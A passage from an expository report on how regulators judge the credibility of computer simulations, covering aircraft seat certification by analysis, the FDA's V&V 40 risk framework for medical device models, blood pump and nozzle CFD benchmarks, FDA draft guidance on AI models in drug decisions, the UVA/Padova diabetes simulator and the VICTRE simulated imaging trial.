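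The comparison uses the peak of each curve and its shape. The error in the peak is the difference between test and simulation, as a percentage of the test value. For the shape, Pellettiere and Moorcroft (2023), in *M&S Issues in the FAA*, cite a measure based on the work of Sprague and Geers. With s(t) as the simulated curve and m(t) as the measured one, the usual form is

M = √(∫s² dt / ∫m² dt) − 1

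P = (1/π) arccos [ ∫s m dt / √(∫s² dt · ∫m² dt) ]

C = √(M² + P²)

M measures the difference in overall size, P measures the difference in timing, and C combines them. If the simulated curve is 10% too high throughout, M is 0.1 and P is zero. If it has the right height but comes too late, P rises and M stays at zero.

The simulated and measured peak loads at the critical floor attachments should agree within 10%, unless the applicant and the FAA have chosen another figure before the programme starts. EASA's memorandum cites a tolerance of 100 units for the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). Pellettiere and Moorcroft, who work for the FAA but give their own views, compare one seat model's results with a test.

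| Quantity | Error in peak | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Lumbar load | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Front left floor load | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Front right floor load | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Rear left floor load | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Rear right floor load | 9.3% | 20.2% |
| Bending of the lower spine (supporting data) | 48.9% | 15.0% |

All the primary peaks are within 10%, but the shapes of both rear floor loads are further off, and spinal bending is wrong by almost half. The applicant has to discuss such deviations in its report because a model can get one peak right through errors that cancel. The NRC wants reactor codes compared with measurements of every important variable for the same reason.

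### Changes that simulation can support

Once the model has passed, the applicant can use it for other seats in the same family, whose main load-bearing components are equivalent. These seats may differ in details such as leg spacing, reinforcements or rivet position. The circular allows changes to the geometry and material of the seat's structure and some changes to fittings and joints. A significant change in how a joint transfers load is a major change, which needs a new physical test unless the FAA grants an exception. Applicants can also use simulation to find the worst configuration and then test that one.

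The predictions must be below the legal limits by a margin. Under the rules that Pellettiere and Moorcroft describe, which predate the 2024 amendments, the predicted lumbar load can be no more than 1,430 pounds and the predicted HIC no more than 890. EASA explains that this margin reflects the variation in experimental data. If the model underestimated the lumbar load in the baseline test by 50 pounds, the cut-off for the Hybrid II, one of the standard dummies, falls by 50 pounds to 1,380, but if it overestimated the load by 50 pounds, the cut-off stays at 1,430.

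A seat manufacturer gets no credit for a model that overpredicts, which prevents the mistake the Columbia team made when it discounted Crater's prediction because the program had overestimated damage before.

### European proposals and flight tests

EASA proposed CM-S-014 in July 2020 to cover simulation across the structural rules for large aircraft, including those on bird strikes, emergency landings and flutter. The memorandum would not be binding, and applicants would have to adapt its general advice to each case. EASA was still reviewing comments on the proposal in December 2025, according to its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*.

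The industry calls this approach "certification by analysis". EASA finds the name somewhat inaccurate, because it suggests that nobody needs to test any more.

Engineers are extending the approach from structures to flight performance and handling. In 2021 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published R-154, a recommended practice for using flight models to reduce the flight testing that supports certification. In Europe, the *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) cover helicopters, for which some tests, such as an engine failure close to the ground, are dangerous. Under these guidelines, engineers start from a particular paragraph of the rules and work out what the simulation must do to show compliance with it. They also judge the simulation's influence on the decision, its predictability and its credibility. Like NASA's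 standard, the guidelines separate the quality of a model from the demands of a particular use.

### Whether fewer tests are enough

Manufacturers want to test less because testing is slow and expensive, as Dhole, Yadav and Olivares argue for seats in *Certification by Analysis of a Typical Aircraft Seat*. Pellettiere and Moorcroft point out that the applicant still has to pay for building the model, the physical tests that support it, and the documentation, so cancelling a test saves less than the price of that test.

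EASA notes that simulation could also lead to safer designs, because engineers can examine many more conditions with a model than in a test programme. Physical tests have errors too, so a single passed test is weaker evidence than it looks. Pellettiere and Moorcroft report that, with some cushions, a one-inch difference in how far the cushion is compressed before the test can change the lumbar load by 400 pounds, more than a quarter of the legal limit.

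Regulators worry about how manufacturers would use the models. EASA calls modern software "deceivingly simple to use" and warns that inexperienced analysts can easily produce results that only seem correct. Neither agency approves software in advance. The FAA has no list of accepted programs and judges the data submitted in each case. Inspectors also have no physical seat to examine after a simulated test.

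Some manufacturers have asked the FAA to approve their modelling procedures so that they can run fewer certification tests. The FAA first observes trial projects in which the company both simulates and tests a seat. Pellettiere and Moorcroft describe several that went wrong. In one, three groups modelled the same seat using a company manual that was supposed to produce predictions accurate to within 10%. Their results for a critical quantity were 60%, 85% and 115% of the permitted value, so two groups would have passed the seat and one would have failed it. The NRC's proposal to rely on reactor owners' programmes carries the same risk.

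In another project, the model predicted 95% of the permitted value, but the test gave 50%. The model erred on the safe side, but by nine times the agreed tolerance of 10%. The company blamed an overly coarse mesh and proposed a new one, but it had not shown that its results converged as the mesh became finer. It had picked the mesh that brought the simulation close to the test, which is calibration and gives little reason to trust the new mesh on a different seat.

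These examples show what a physical test can catch, but they were selected from unfinished projects, so they don't show how often seat simulations fail. The FAA approved no unsafe design on the basis of these simulations. In one trial, the simulation predicted that the seat would stay attached to the floor, but it broke loose in the test. The applicant argued that the process had worked, because the test had exposed the problem and the final design was safe. FAA staff replied that it had failed, because the applicant was asking for approval of a procedure that would no longer include the test.

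## Computer models in medical device approvals

Makers of heart valves, stents and blood pumps want to know what a device will do inside a patient, where they can measure very little, whereas an aircraft seat model only has to match a dummy's instruments. When they apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval, they often include simulations, for example of the stresses in a metal implant. The FDA found that many applications gave no clear reason to trust the model. In November 2023 it published recommendations, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions*, which extend a 2018 ASME standard called V&V 40.

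V&V 40 helps a manufacturer decide how much verification and validation is enough for a model. It doesn't explain how to do this work, since V&V 20 and other standards already do. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues give V&V 40's main principle in *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework*: the requirements should be in proportion to the risk of using the model.

### The question and the model's role

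The FDA's version has nine steps, which its staff explained in a webinar of the same title (2024). The manufacturer starts with the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help address. It should be about the device or the patient, not about the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A suitable question for a metal implant would be whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial load it is likely to bear.

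The next step is to describe the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. The description covers what the model includes, where its main inputs come from and which outputs matter. It must also list any other evidence that will help answer the question, such as bench tests (laboratory tests of the device outside a living body), animal studies or clinical trials.

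The manufacturer then assesses the model risk, the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision and so to harm. It has two components. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome could be if the answer is wrong. *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) combines the two on a scale from 1 to 5.

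| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

To assess decision consequence, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong answer to the question would be, whether the answer came from a model or other evidence. Influence depends on the context of use. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* gives the example of a manufacturer checking how well an artificial heart valve lets blood through. The simulation has high influence if it replaces the usual flow tests and lower influence if the manufacturer combines it with experiments.

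A model's risk score reflects the consequences of a wrong decision, weighted by how much the decision relies on the model, as the presenter explained at the FDA's webinar. It does not estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, and the model's quality is considered later. The scale also gives some very different situations the same score. A model scores 3 if it alone determines a decision where an error would cause only minor inconvenience, or if it plays a small part in a decision that could kill someone.

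A manufacturer can change a model's risk, and therefore the evidence required, by redefining the context of use. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the committee that wrote the standard, advises manufacturers to consider this if they can't carry out their validation plan. This is reasonable if the manufacturer adds physical tests and relies less on the model. But a reviewer has to check that the added tests could answer the question without much help from the model, since otherwise the model's influence hasn't really fallen.

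### Kinds of evidence

The V&V 40 committee mostly had controlled bench tests in mind. The FDA wanted to cover models that can't be tested on a bench, so it recognises eight kinds of evidence. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) lists them.

| Evidence | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Code verification | Tests for mistakes in the program |
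| Calibration | How well the model fits data after analysts tune its parameters to them |
| Bench test validation | Comparison with independent laboratory tests |
| In vivo validation | Comparison with independent data from animals or patients |
| Population-based validation | Comparison of a group of simulated patients with statistics from a real population |
| Emergent behaviour | Known phenomena that the model reproduces although nobody built them in |
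| Plausibility | Reasons for the choice of equations, assumptions and inputs |
| Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification in the context of use | Numerical error and uncertainty in the simulations that answer the question |

The FDA recommends that every application include code verification, an estimate of numerical error and some evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour. Validation is the obvious way to provide that evidence, but the FDA also allows calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility. A manufacturer could therefore submit a model that nobody has compared with independent data. Roache would call such a model unvalidated, and its manufacturer would presumably struggle to justify it for a high-risk use.

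### Goals and the final judgement

For each kind of evidence, the manufacturer picks credibility factors, which are the separate aspects of the work that a reviewer can assess. V&V 40 has 13 of these factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists in a table. They include software quality, numerical error, the form of the model, its inputs, the test samples and the comparison of outputs.

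Each factor has a gradation, a list of activities from least to most rigorous. For test samples, the lowest level is a single sample, the middle level is several samples but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. For comparing outputs, the lowest level in ASME's early slides is judging two plots by eye. The next level is calculating the differences, the third also includes the uncertainty of either the simulation or the experiment, and the highest includes both uncertainties. A V&V 20 analysis would reach the highest level.

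The manufacturer chooses a target level for each factor according to the model risk. The risk scale has five steps and most factors have three levels, so they don't match exactly. If the risk falls between two levels, FDA staff suggest choosing the higher one by default, though the manufacturer may argue for another.

Before gathering the evidence, the manufacturer explains why it would be sufficient. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit this plan for comment. Explaining the plan in advance is a useful precaution, because people find it easier to set a demanding target before they know whether their model will meet it.

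Once this work is done, the manufacturer judges whether the results support the intended use and writes a report. The manufacturer should consider whether the tests covered all the relevant features of the model and how far the predictions are from the safety limit. If the model missed a target, the manufacturer may still argue that the evidence is adequate. No formula derives the final judgement from the levels achieved. Pathmanathan calls it a "subjective decision" that draws on engineering and clinical experience.

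The webinar's audience also asked whether a manufacturer could get a Class III device, the highest-risk category, approved on simulations alone if clinical tests were impractical. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, said this was possible in theory but hard in practice, because both influence and consequence would be at or near their maximum. He thought a mixture of clinical and simulated data was more realistic.

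### One blood pump in two uses

Morrison and colleagues apply the method to a centrifugal pump, in which a spinning rotor drives the blood. Where layers of blood slide past each other at very different speeds, the resulting shear stress can cause haemolysis, in which red cells tear open and release their haemoglobin. Functioning kidneys can clear some of the haemoglobin, so designers try to keep haemolysis at a clinically acceptable level.

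The model first calculates the flow through the pump by computational fluid dynamics (CFD), then converts the flow into damage with an empirical formula:

HI = A τ^β t^α

HI is the fraction of haemoglobin that escapes in one pass through the pump, τ is the shear stress, and t is the time a cell spends under it. Engineers fit the constants A, α and β to experiments. Small errors in the flow can grow in this step. If β is 2, a shear stress that is 10% too low gives a damage estimate 19% too low. Goodin and Taskin add that published values of the constants vary and that engineers usually have to recalibrate them to match laboratory measurements.

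In both uses, the question of interest is whether the haemolysis caused by the flow is acceptable for the intended use. In the first, the pump supports a patient during a heart operation. Engineers use the model to identify the two combinations of flow rate and rotor speed likely to do the most damage, then measure haemolysis at both and at one low flow rate. These measurements answer much of the question. The pump also runs for a matter of hours and stays outside the body, so replacing it doesn't require surgery.

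In the second use, surgeons implant the pump to assist a failing heart. It has to work at 2 to 6 litres a minute and 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. The engineers now also use the model to predict haemolysis at two further extreme conditions, for which they have no laboratory data. Morrison and colleagues rate the model's influence as high because it is the only source of evidence at those conditions. They also rate the consequence as high, since a patient whose pump damages the blood may need another operation. Together, these ratings give a model risk of 5.

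The engineers' verification must be correspondingly thorough. They check the damage formula against published benchmarks, refine the mesh, estimate the remaining numerical error in velocity and haemolysis, and document the software's quality. For validation, they measure velocities and haemolysis five times at each of the three tested conditions and calculate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results. They express haemolysis as a multiple of the level in a pump already approved for patients, so the limit is 1.

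The table shows the conclusions for the implanted pump. The haemolysis figures behind them are invented for the example.

| Condition | Laboratory data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | May exceed the limit, given the uncertainty in both test and model |
| 4 | No | Acceptable, if the errors are like those at condition 1 |
| 5 | No | Model not credible enough to decide |

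The model therefore can't replace the missing test at condition 5. Its result at condition 4 depends on an assumption that no measurement at that condition has confirmed. Goodin and Taskin suggest animal tests or a measured comparison with a pump already on the market.

The risk table isolates the effect of replacing a test, which comparing the two uses can't do because they differ in consequence as well as influence. If the manufacturer measured haemolysis at all five conditions and used the model only as support, the model's influence could fall to low. The score would then drop from 5 to 3, even though a bad pump would be just as dangerous.

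Another study that Goodin and Taskin describe is an example of a score of 3. It modeled blood flow in the heart's left ventricle after surgeons attach a pump. The engineers wanted to know which pump speeds would supply enough blood and let the aortic valve open fully. A wrong answer could contribute to blood clots or death, so they rated the consequence as high. But they planned to use the model only for early design, with animal tests and clinical trials to follow, so they rated its influence as low.

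They compared the model with six experiments on a mock circulation, a laboratory loop that imitates the heart and blood vessels. Agreement was best in the middle of the operating range and worst at high pump speed. The model met or exceeded the targets for medium risk, but it did not reach the highest level on every factor. Goodin and Taskin consider the highest level crucial for a model that will influence safety decisions, so the same evidence would not be enough to let the manufacturer skip the later tests.

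### From the laboratory to the patient

V&V 40 has two factors for assessing applicability, which is how well the validation evidence supports the context of use. The first is whether the manufacturer has validated the same quantity it will rely on. This is easy to show for the blood pump, because haemolysis is both the measured quantity and the one that matters. The second is how close the test conditions are to the conditions of use.

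Malinauskas et al. (2017), in *FDA Benchmark Medical Device Flow Models for CFD Validation*, describe how engineers tested this type of pump for the FDA. They measured velocities by lighting up tiny particles in the fluid and photographing them, which requires a transparent liquid. They therefore replaced the blood with a solution of sodium iodide, glycerine and water, which is more than one and a half times as dense as blood. To carry the results over to blood, they matched two dimensionless groups:

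Re = ρΩD²/μ and φ = Q/(ΩD³)

The Reynolds number, Re, measures the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity, and the flow coefficient, φ, measures the flow rate relative to the rotor's speed. Here ρ and μ are the fluid's density and viscosity, Ω and D are the rotor's speed and diameter, and Q is the flow rate. Matching both groups meant running the pump about 10% slower than with blood and reducing the flow rate by about the same percentage. Reactor engineers use the same kind of argument to apply results from a small facility to a power plant.

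The argument covers velocities but not blood damage, because the solution contains no red cells. The engineers tested haemolysis with pig blood at 25 °C, not human blood at body temperature, about 37 °C. The results may hold only for the blood and pump tested. Malinauskas et al. also cite a study in which formulas with constants from other laboratories failed to reproduce the absolute amount of haemolysis, though one method could still be used for relative comparisons.

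Engineers have good reason to express haemolysis as a multiple of the level in an approved pump. If they run both pumps with the same blood, an unusually fragile batch raises both figures, and much of the effect cancels in the ratio. The manufacturer then has to assume that the pump that damages pig blood more would also damage human blood more, which is a weaker assumption than that a pump damages both kinds of blood equally.

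Results from repeated blood tests also vary a lot. At the six conditions in the FDA's study, the standard deviation between repeats ranged from 58% to 133% of the mean. With 16 repeats at each condition, the mean has a standard uncertainty of roughly 15% to 33%. Haemolysis did not differ significantly among conditions 2 to 5, so researchers can't use those measurements to check whether a model ranks the four correctly.

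Sometimes a bench test is the only practical way to check a model. A metal implant can heat up during an MRI scan, and FDA staff point out that models of this heating are very hard to validate with clinical data. Manufacturers can measure the heating in a laboratory set-up instead, but they must still explain why the set-up is similar enough to a body.

### The nozzle and pump benchmarks

The FDA organised two open benchmarks to find out how well engineers could predict such flows. The first used a nozzle, a tube that narrows gradually to a throat and then widens abruptly. Three laboratories measured the flow at five rates, from smooth to turbulent. *FDA's Nozzle Numerical Simulation Challenge* notes that 28 groups from around the world submitted simulations over the same period, so they had no published results to tune their models to.

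The simulations differed considerably from each other and from the measurements. Most groups predicted the speed along the centre line reasonably well as far as the throat. The largest errors came after the sudden widening, where the flow separates from the wall and leaves slowly circulating zones at the sides. Blood lingers in such zones, which makes clots more likely to form. The errors were worst at Reynolds numbers of 2,000 and 3,500, close to the transition from smooth to turbulent flow. Some of the disagreement at 2,000 may come from the experiments. The laboratories agreed to within 10% at the other flow rates but differed more at this one, where the downstream flow was very sensitive to conditions at the inlet.

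The participants also rated their own expertise, but *Fluid–Structure Interaction Analyses of Biological Systems Using Smoothed-Particle Hydrodynamics* reports that these ratings did not track accuracy. Some self-described experts had results far from the measurements, while some beginners came close. This doesn't mean that training is useless, because people are poor judges of their own skill, but it is a strong reason for a regulator not to accept an analyst's credentials in place of validation. Glaeser and colleagues approved reactor methods only on the condition that the users were skilled, and the nozzle results suggest that a regulator would have trouble identifying skilled users without a test.

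The second benchmark was the blood pump, for which 23 participants submitted 24 simulations. For the pressure across the pump, 57% of the predictions were within one standard deviation of the measured mean. The flow leaving the pump was harder to predict. At one high flow rate, it formed a jet towards the outer wall of the outlet. Of the 12 simulations that Malinauskas et al. compared with the measurements, seven predicted the jet on the correct side, three on the opposite side and two in the middle. Only two of the 12 predicted both its position and its speed accurately. Malinauskas et al. warn that predicting the pressure correctly does not validate the rest of the model.

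Only eight of the 24 simulations included haemolysis, and three of those had absolute figures that didn't match their relative ones. The relative predictions varied widely even though seven participants used the same type of formula. These results support the advice given at the time in an international standard for implanted circulatory devices, which recommended that engineers use CFD only during design, and to compare designs rather than to predict absolute values.

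After the nozzle study, the organisers drew up 21 guidelines for good practice, which include justifying the turbulence model and refining the mesh. But guidelines don't settle how accurate a simulation has to be. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes that the acceptable error should depend on how close the result is to the safety limit. With S for the simulated shear stress, D for the measured one and T for the stress at which red cells break, one compares

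|S − D| with |T − S|

Suppose cells break at a stress of 150 pascals (Pa) and the simulation is wrong by 20 Pa. If it predicts 50 Pa, the error hardly matters, but if it predicts 140 Pa, the true stress could be above the limit. A fixed tolerance, such as the FAA's 10% for seats, would treat the two cases alike.

The method works only if S is the right quantity. The nozzle paper applied it to viscous shear stress. Later laser measurements found peak viscous stresses below 100 Pa and turbulent stresses of 1,000 to 2,000 Pa, and Malinauskas et al. note that the turbulent stresses may affect predictions of haemolysis. A simulation could therefore show a wide margin on viscous stress and still miss the main source of damage.

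### Why standalone machine learning is outside the guidance

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built from first principles, such as the laws of motion or a known biological mechanism. It excludes standalone machine learning and other models that only fit patterns in data. FDA staff describe the two kinds of model as ends of a spectrum, with many hybrids between them.

Much of the framework assumes that a model has governing equations. Code verification depends on them, and evidence of plausibility includes the reasons for choosing them. Equations can also help justify a prediction outside the tested range, as the Reynolds number does when engineers replace blood with a salt solution. A neural network trained on patient records has no such equations. Trust in it depends mainly on whether its training data resemble the patients it will be used on, and whether its test data are independent.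 None of V&V 40's 13 factors deals directly with training data.

For hybrid models, FDA staff recommend separating the physics-based and learned parts as far as possible. The manufacturer then applies the guidance to the physics-based part and uses the agency's other resources for the learned part. Separating them may be difficult, since Wu and colleagues found entangled uncertainties in learned models. FDA staff said they hoped to publish more specific advice and encouraged manufacturers to consult the agency early.

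The FDA distinguishes physics models from data-driven models by how they are built, not by what they describe. A theory that derives a network's behaviour from the gradient descent rule has governing equations, so it would be closer to a physics model than to the network it describes. A curve fitted to the results of earlier training runs would count as a data-driven model.

### The draft guidance on AI in drug decisions

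In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar procedure for AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In the draft's seven steps, developers define the question of interest, define the context of use, assess the model risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate. *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that model risk again combines model influence and decision consequence. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery.

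BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes one of the FDA's examples. A company is testing a drug with a life-threatening side effect and uses an AI model to predict which participants are at risk. Those with a high predicted risk stay in hospital for monitoring, and the others go home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone determines who stays. The consequence is also high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction away from medical care. If doctors also reviewed each case using other information, the model's influence would be lower, provided they didn't simply follow its prediction.

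The example shows that the early steps of V&V 40 work without any physics. A company can assess what depends on a model and how bad a mistake would be even if nobody understands how the model reaches its output. To show that the model is accurate enough, however, the company needs evidence suited to machine learning.

Respondents wanted more detail. According to RAPS's *Stakeholders seek clarity*, the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development, asked how the FDA would evaluate generative AI and how developers should use the risk matrix. The document still appears to be a draft, since the software vendor IntuitionLabs described it as one in October 2026 in *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained*.

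## Simulated patients in place of animal and human trials

A model of a blood pump predicts what one device does to blood, but a regulator also needs to know how a device performs across many different patients. Manufacturers usually learn this from animal studies and clinical trials. Some now try to replace part of that work with an in silico clinical trial. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a computational study that evaluates a medical intervention on a cohort of patient models, called a virtual cohort.

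A virtual cohort has to reproduce the average patient, how much patients vary, and which traits tend to occur together, whereas a simulated crash test uses a single dummy.

### A simulator of type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood. They have to inject it, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, low blood glucose that can lead to unconsciousness or death. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and uses an algorithm to control an insulin pump. Developers had to test such algorithms on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for the animal trials. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), who developed the simulator, describe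 it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*.

The 2008 version had 13 differential equations and 26 adjustable parameters. Two of the equations track glucose, in the blood (G_p) and in the tissues (G_t):

dG_p/dt = P + R − U_b − E − k₁G_p + k₂G_t

dG_t/dt = k₁G_p − k₂G_t − U_t

P is the glucose the body produces itself, mainly in the liver, and R is the glucose arriving from a meal. U_b is the constant amount that the brain and red blood cells use. E is the loss through the kidneys, which begins only above a certain glucose level. The terms with k₁ and k₂ describe glucose moving between blood and tissues. Insulin lowers P and raises U_t, the amount that muscle and other tissues use:

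U_t = (V₀ + V_x X) G_t / (K + G_t)

Here X is the action of insulin in the tissues, which lags behind the insulin level in the blood, and V_x measures how strongly a particular person's tissues respond to it. V₀ is the uptake capacity when X is zero, and K sets how quickly uptake levels off as glucose rises. Other equations describe how food moves through the stomach and gut, and how insulin moves from the pump to the blood and liver.

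Each virtual subject is one set of parameter values. The developers created 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children by drawing sets from a joint distribution, which describes how often different values occur together. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, they generated the adults first, then obtained the children and adolescents with higher and lower values of insulin sensitivity. Real children may differ from adults in other ways, so the developers needed separate data to check the virtual children.

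They compared the cohort with the range of insulin correction factors (how much one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose) among children and adults with the disease, with glucose records of children from a clinical trial, and with records of adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia. The 2009 paper lists these comparisons but does not report how large the errors were.

The developers compared the errors of the simulated glucose sensors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions, but that doesn't show that they are the same. For example, 2.9% of the real readings were 20 to 30 mg/dl too low, compared with 1.9% of the simulated ones.

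### What the acceptance covered

The simulator let developers test situations that would be too dangerous to create in a person. In one simulated failure, a faulty pump emptied its reservoir of 300 units of insulin at full speed. In a virtual subject at the cohort's 99th percentile for insulin sensitivity, blood glucose fell from a normal 110 mg/dl to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes. In a subject with very low sensitivity, the same drop took more than two hours. An alarm that gives the user an hour to react would therefore protect only some patients.

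In April 2008 the FDA permitted a clinical trial of an insulin algorithm based on simulations alone. Kovatchev and colleagues say that the FDA accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments but did not approve it in general, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials and "not a substitute for" them. Simulations could rule out a poor algorithm but could not guarantee that a promising one would work in people.

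Human trials followed immediately. By June 2009, researchers had tested the system on 20 patients in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier, according to the University of Virginia. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody has since used animal experiments to design such algorithms.

The FDA's decision is easier to defend because the simulator replaced animal trials. Its developers argue that 300 varied virtual subjects probably represent the differences between patients better than a small group of animals. It also helps that the next step was a supervised trial, in which doctors could intervene if a patient's glucose fell. Selling the system for unsupervised use at home would have needed much stronger evidence.

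### What later versions corrected

The human trials soon showed that the simulator understated the risk of hypoglycaemia. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* acknowledges that patients using automated delivery had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual subjects did. The simulator had passed a check against induced hypoglycaemia in 2008, but that check did not test how often hypoglycaemia would occur when an algorithm controlled the pump.

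Part of the fault was in the formula for U_t. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) drew on new evidence that insulin acts more strongly once glucose drops below a threshold. The 2008 formula left out this increase, so a virtual subject's glucose would tend to stop falling too soon. Drawing more virtual subjects would not have revealed the problem, because they all used the same formula. The revised simulator, which the FDA accepted in 2013, corrected the formula and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose.

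Some uses of the simulator also went beyond its validation domain. Its developers had designed it for a single meal, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, yet the 2009 paper compares two algorithms in a simulation of three days with three meals a day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast, lunch and dinner. The developers knew in 2009 that insulin sensitivity could change during the day, but left this out because they had no numbers for it.

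Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added variation in insulin sensitivity over the day to the simulator in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. The human data on this variation were limited. *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients were less sensitive to insulin at breakfast than later in the day, but that the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

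### A simulated trial of breast imaging

The FDA's own researchers tried to reproduce a whole human trial in a project called VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation). The question was whether digital breast tomosynthesis could replace digital mammography for breast cancer screening. Mammography produces a flat X-ray image, in which normal tissue can hide a tumour. In tomosynthesis, the X-ray tube moves along an arc and takes a series of images, which a computer combines into slices through the breast.

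The manufacturer Siemens had already answered the question of whether digital breast tomosynthesis could replace full-field digital mammography for one of its machines. In a trial that ran from 2012 to 2016, 31 radiologists read images of 326 women, each of whom had both examinations and therefore received a double dose of radiation. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated version of the trial.

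The researchers generated 3,000 virtual breasts with randomly placed fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels, in four categories of density. They excluded 14, mostly because of computing errors, which left 2,986. A finite element program compressed each breast, as a mammography machine does. The researchers then inserted lesions into 1,944 of the compressed breasts. Each lesion was either a 5 mm mass with spiky edges or a cluster of five tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer.

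Next, a program followed individual X-rays through the breast to the detector and produced both kinds of image. Finally, 30 computational readers, statistical algorithms trained on different sets of images, scored small regions of the images for the presence of a lesion.

Both trials measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader scores an image with a lesion higher than an image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The table shows the results with their standard errors. The last column is the difference between the two trials divided by their combined standard error.

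| Result | VICTRE | Human trial | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, mammography | 0.901 ± 0.006 | 0.818 ± 0.019 | 4.2 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.861 ± 0.019 | 5.1 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis | 0.059 ± 0.006 | 0.043 ± 0.017 | 0.9 |
| Gain for masses | 0.090 ± 0.008 | 0.065 ± 0.017 | 1.3 |
| Gain for calcifications | 0.027 ± 0.004 | −0.047 ± 0.032 | 2.3 |

The simulated readers did much better than the radiologists with both methods. Their task was easier because they knew exactly where a lesion might be, while the radiologists had to search whole images. Much of this overestimate cancels when one method is compared with the other, as it does when engineers compare a new blood pump with an approved one. The overall gains for the simulated readers and the radiologists agree to within one standard error.

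That agreement is not very precise. By the reasoning of V&V 20, the simulation's error in the gain is between about −0.002 and 0.034, even before allowing for uncertainty in the simulation's inputs. An error of 0.034 would be most of the gain measured in the human trial.

The two trials found opposite effects for calcifications. Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because both trials found a larger gain for masses than for calcifications. They suggest that the simulated calcifications looked too sharp because virtual patients don't move. Tomosynthesis takes longer than mammography, so movement could blur its images more. The human result rests on only 29 calcified lesions and is within two standard errors of zero, so the comparison can't show which trial was closer to the truth.

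### Whether the comparison was blind

VICTRE was not strictly a blind prediction, because the human trial had ended before the researchers finished building their models, and they used that trial to design their simulated one. However, they did not analyse the simulated tomosynthesis results while developing the models, and they fixed all the models before the pilot study in late 2017 and the main computations in 2018.

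They also adjusted the simulated lesions until mammography performed about as well as published studies had reported, so the mammography score partly reflects that tuning. The gain from tomosynthesis is a better test, but it too partly depends on the tuning, because it varies with how hard the lesions are to see. Mammography already scored 0.971 on the simulated calcifications, so tomosynthesis could have improved on it by at most 0.029.

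The researchers conclude that the FDA would have reached a similar decision from the simulation. They estimate that VICTRE needed a third of the human trial's resources and took 1.75 years instead of four. But the FDA based its actual decision on the human trial, so VICTRE did not replace that trial, though its results suggest that a simulation might have. Pathmanathan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a clinical trial with more than 100,000 patients was under way to compare the two methods.

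### Checking a cohort against the population behind it

Developers usually build a virtual cohort from measurements of real patients. Showing that its average and spread match those same patients checks the calibration, not the predictions. Pathmanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, warn that even matching a separate but similar population can give false reassurance. The cohort may still give the "right answer for the wrong reason", because errors in the patient and device models can cancel. The researchers recommend checking each part of the simulation as well as the final result.

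A stricter method is to split the data from each patient. In one study, researchers built models of seven patients' hearts from the response to one pattern of electrical pacing, then tested each model on the same patient's response to a second pattern. This method works only if each virtual patient corresponds to a real one. Because VICTRE's virtual patients don't represent specific real people, researchers can compare them only with a population.

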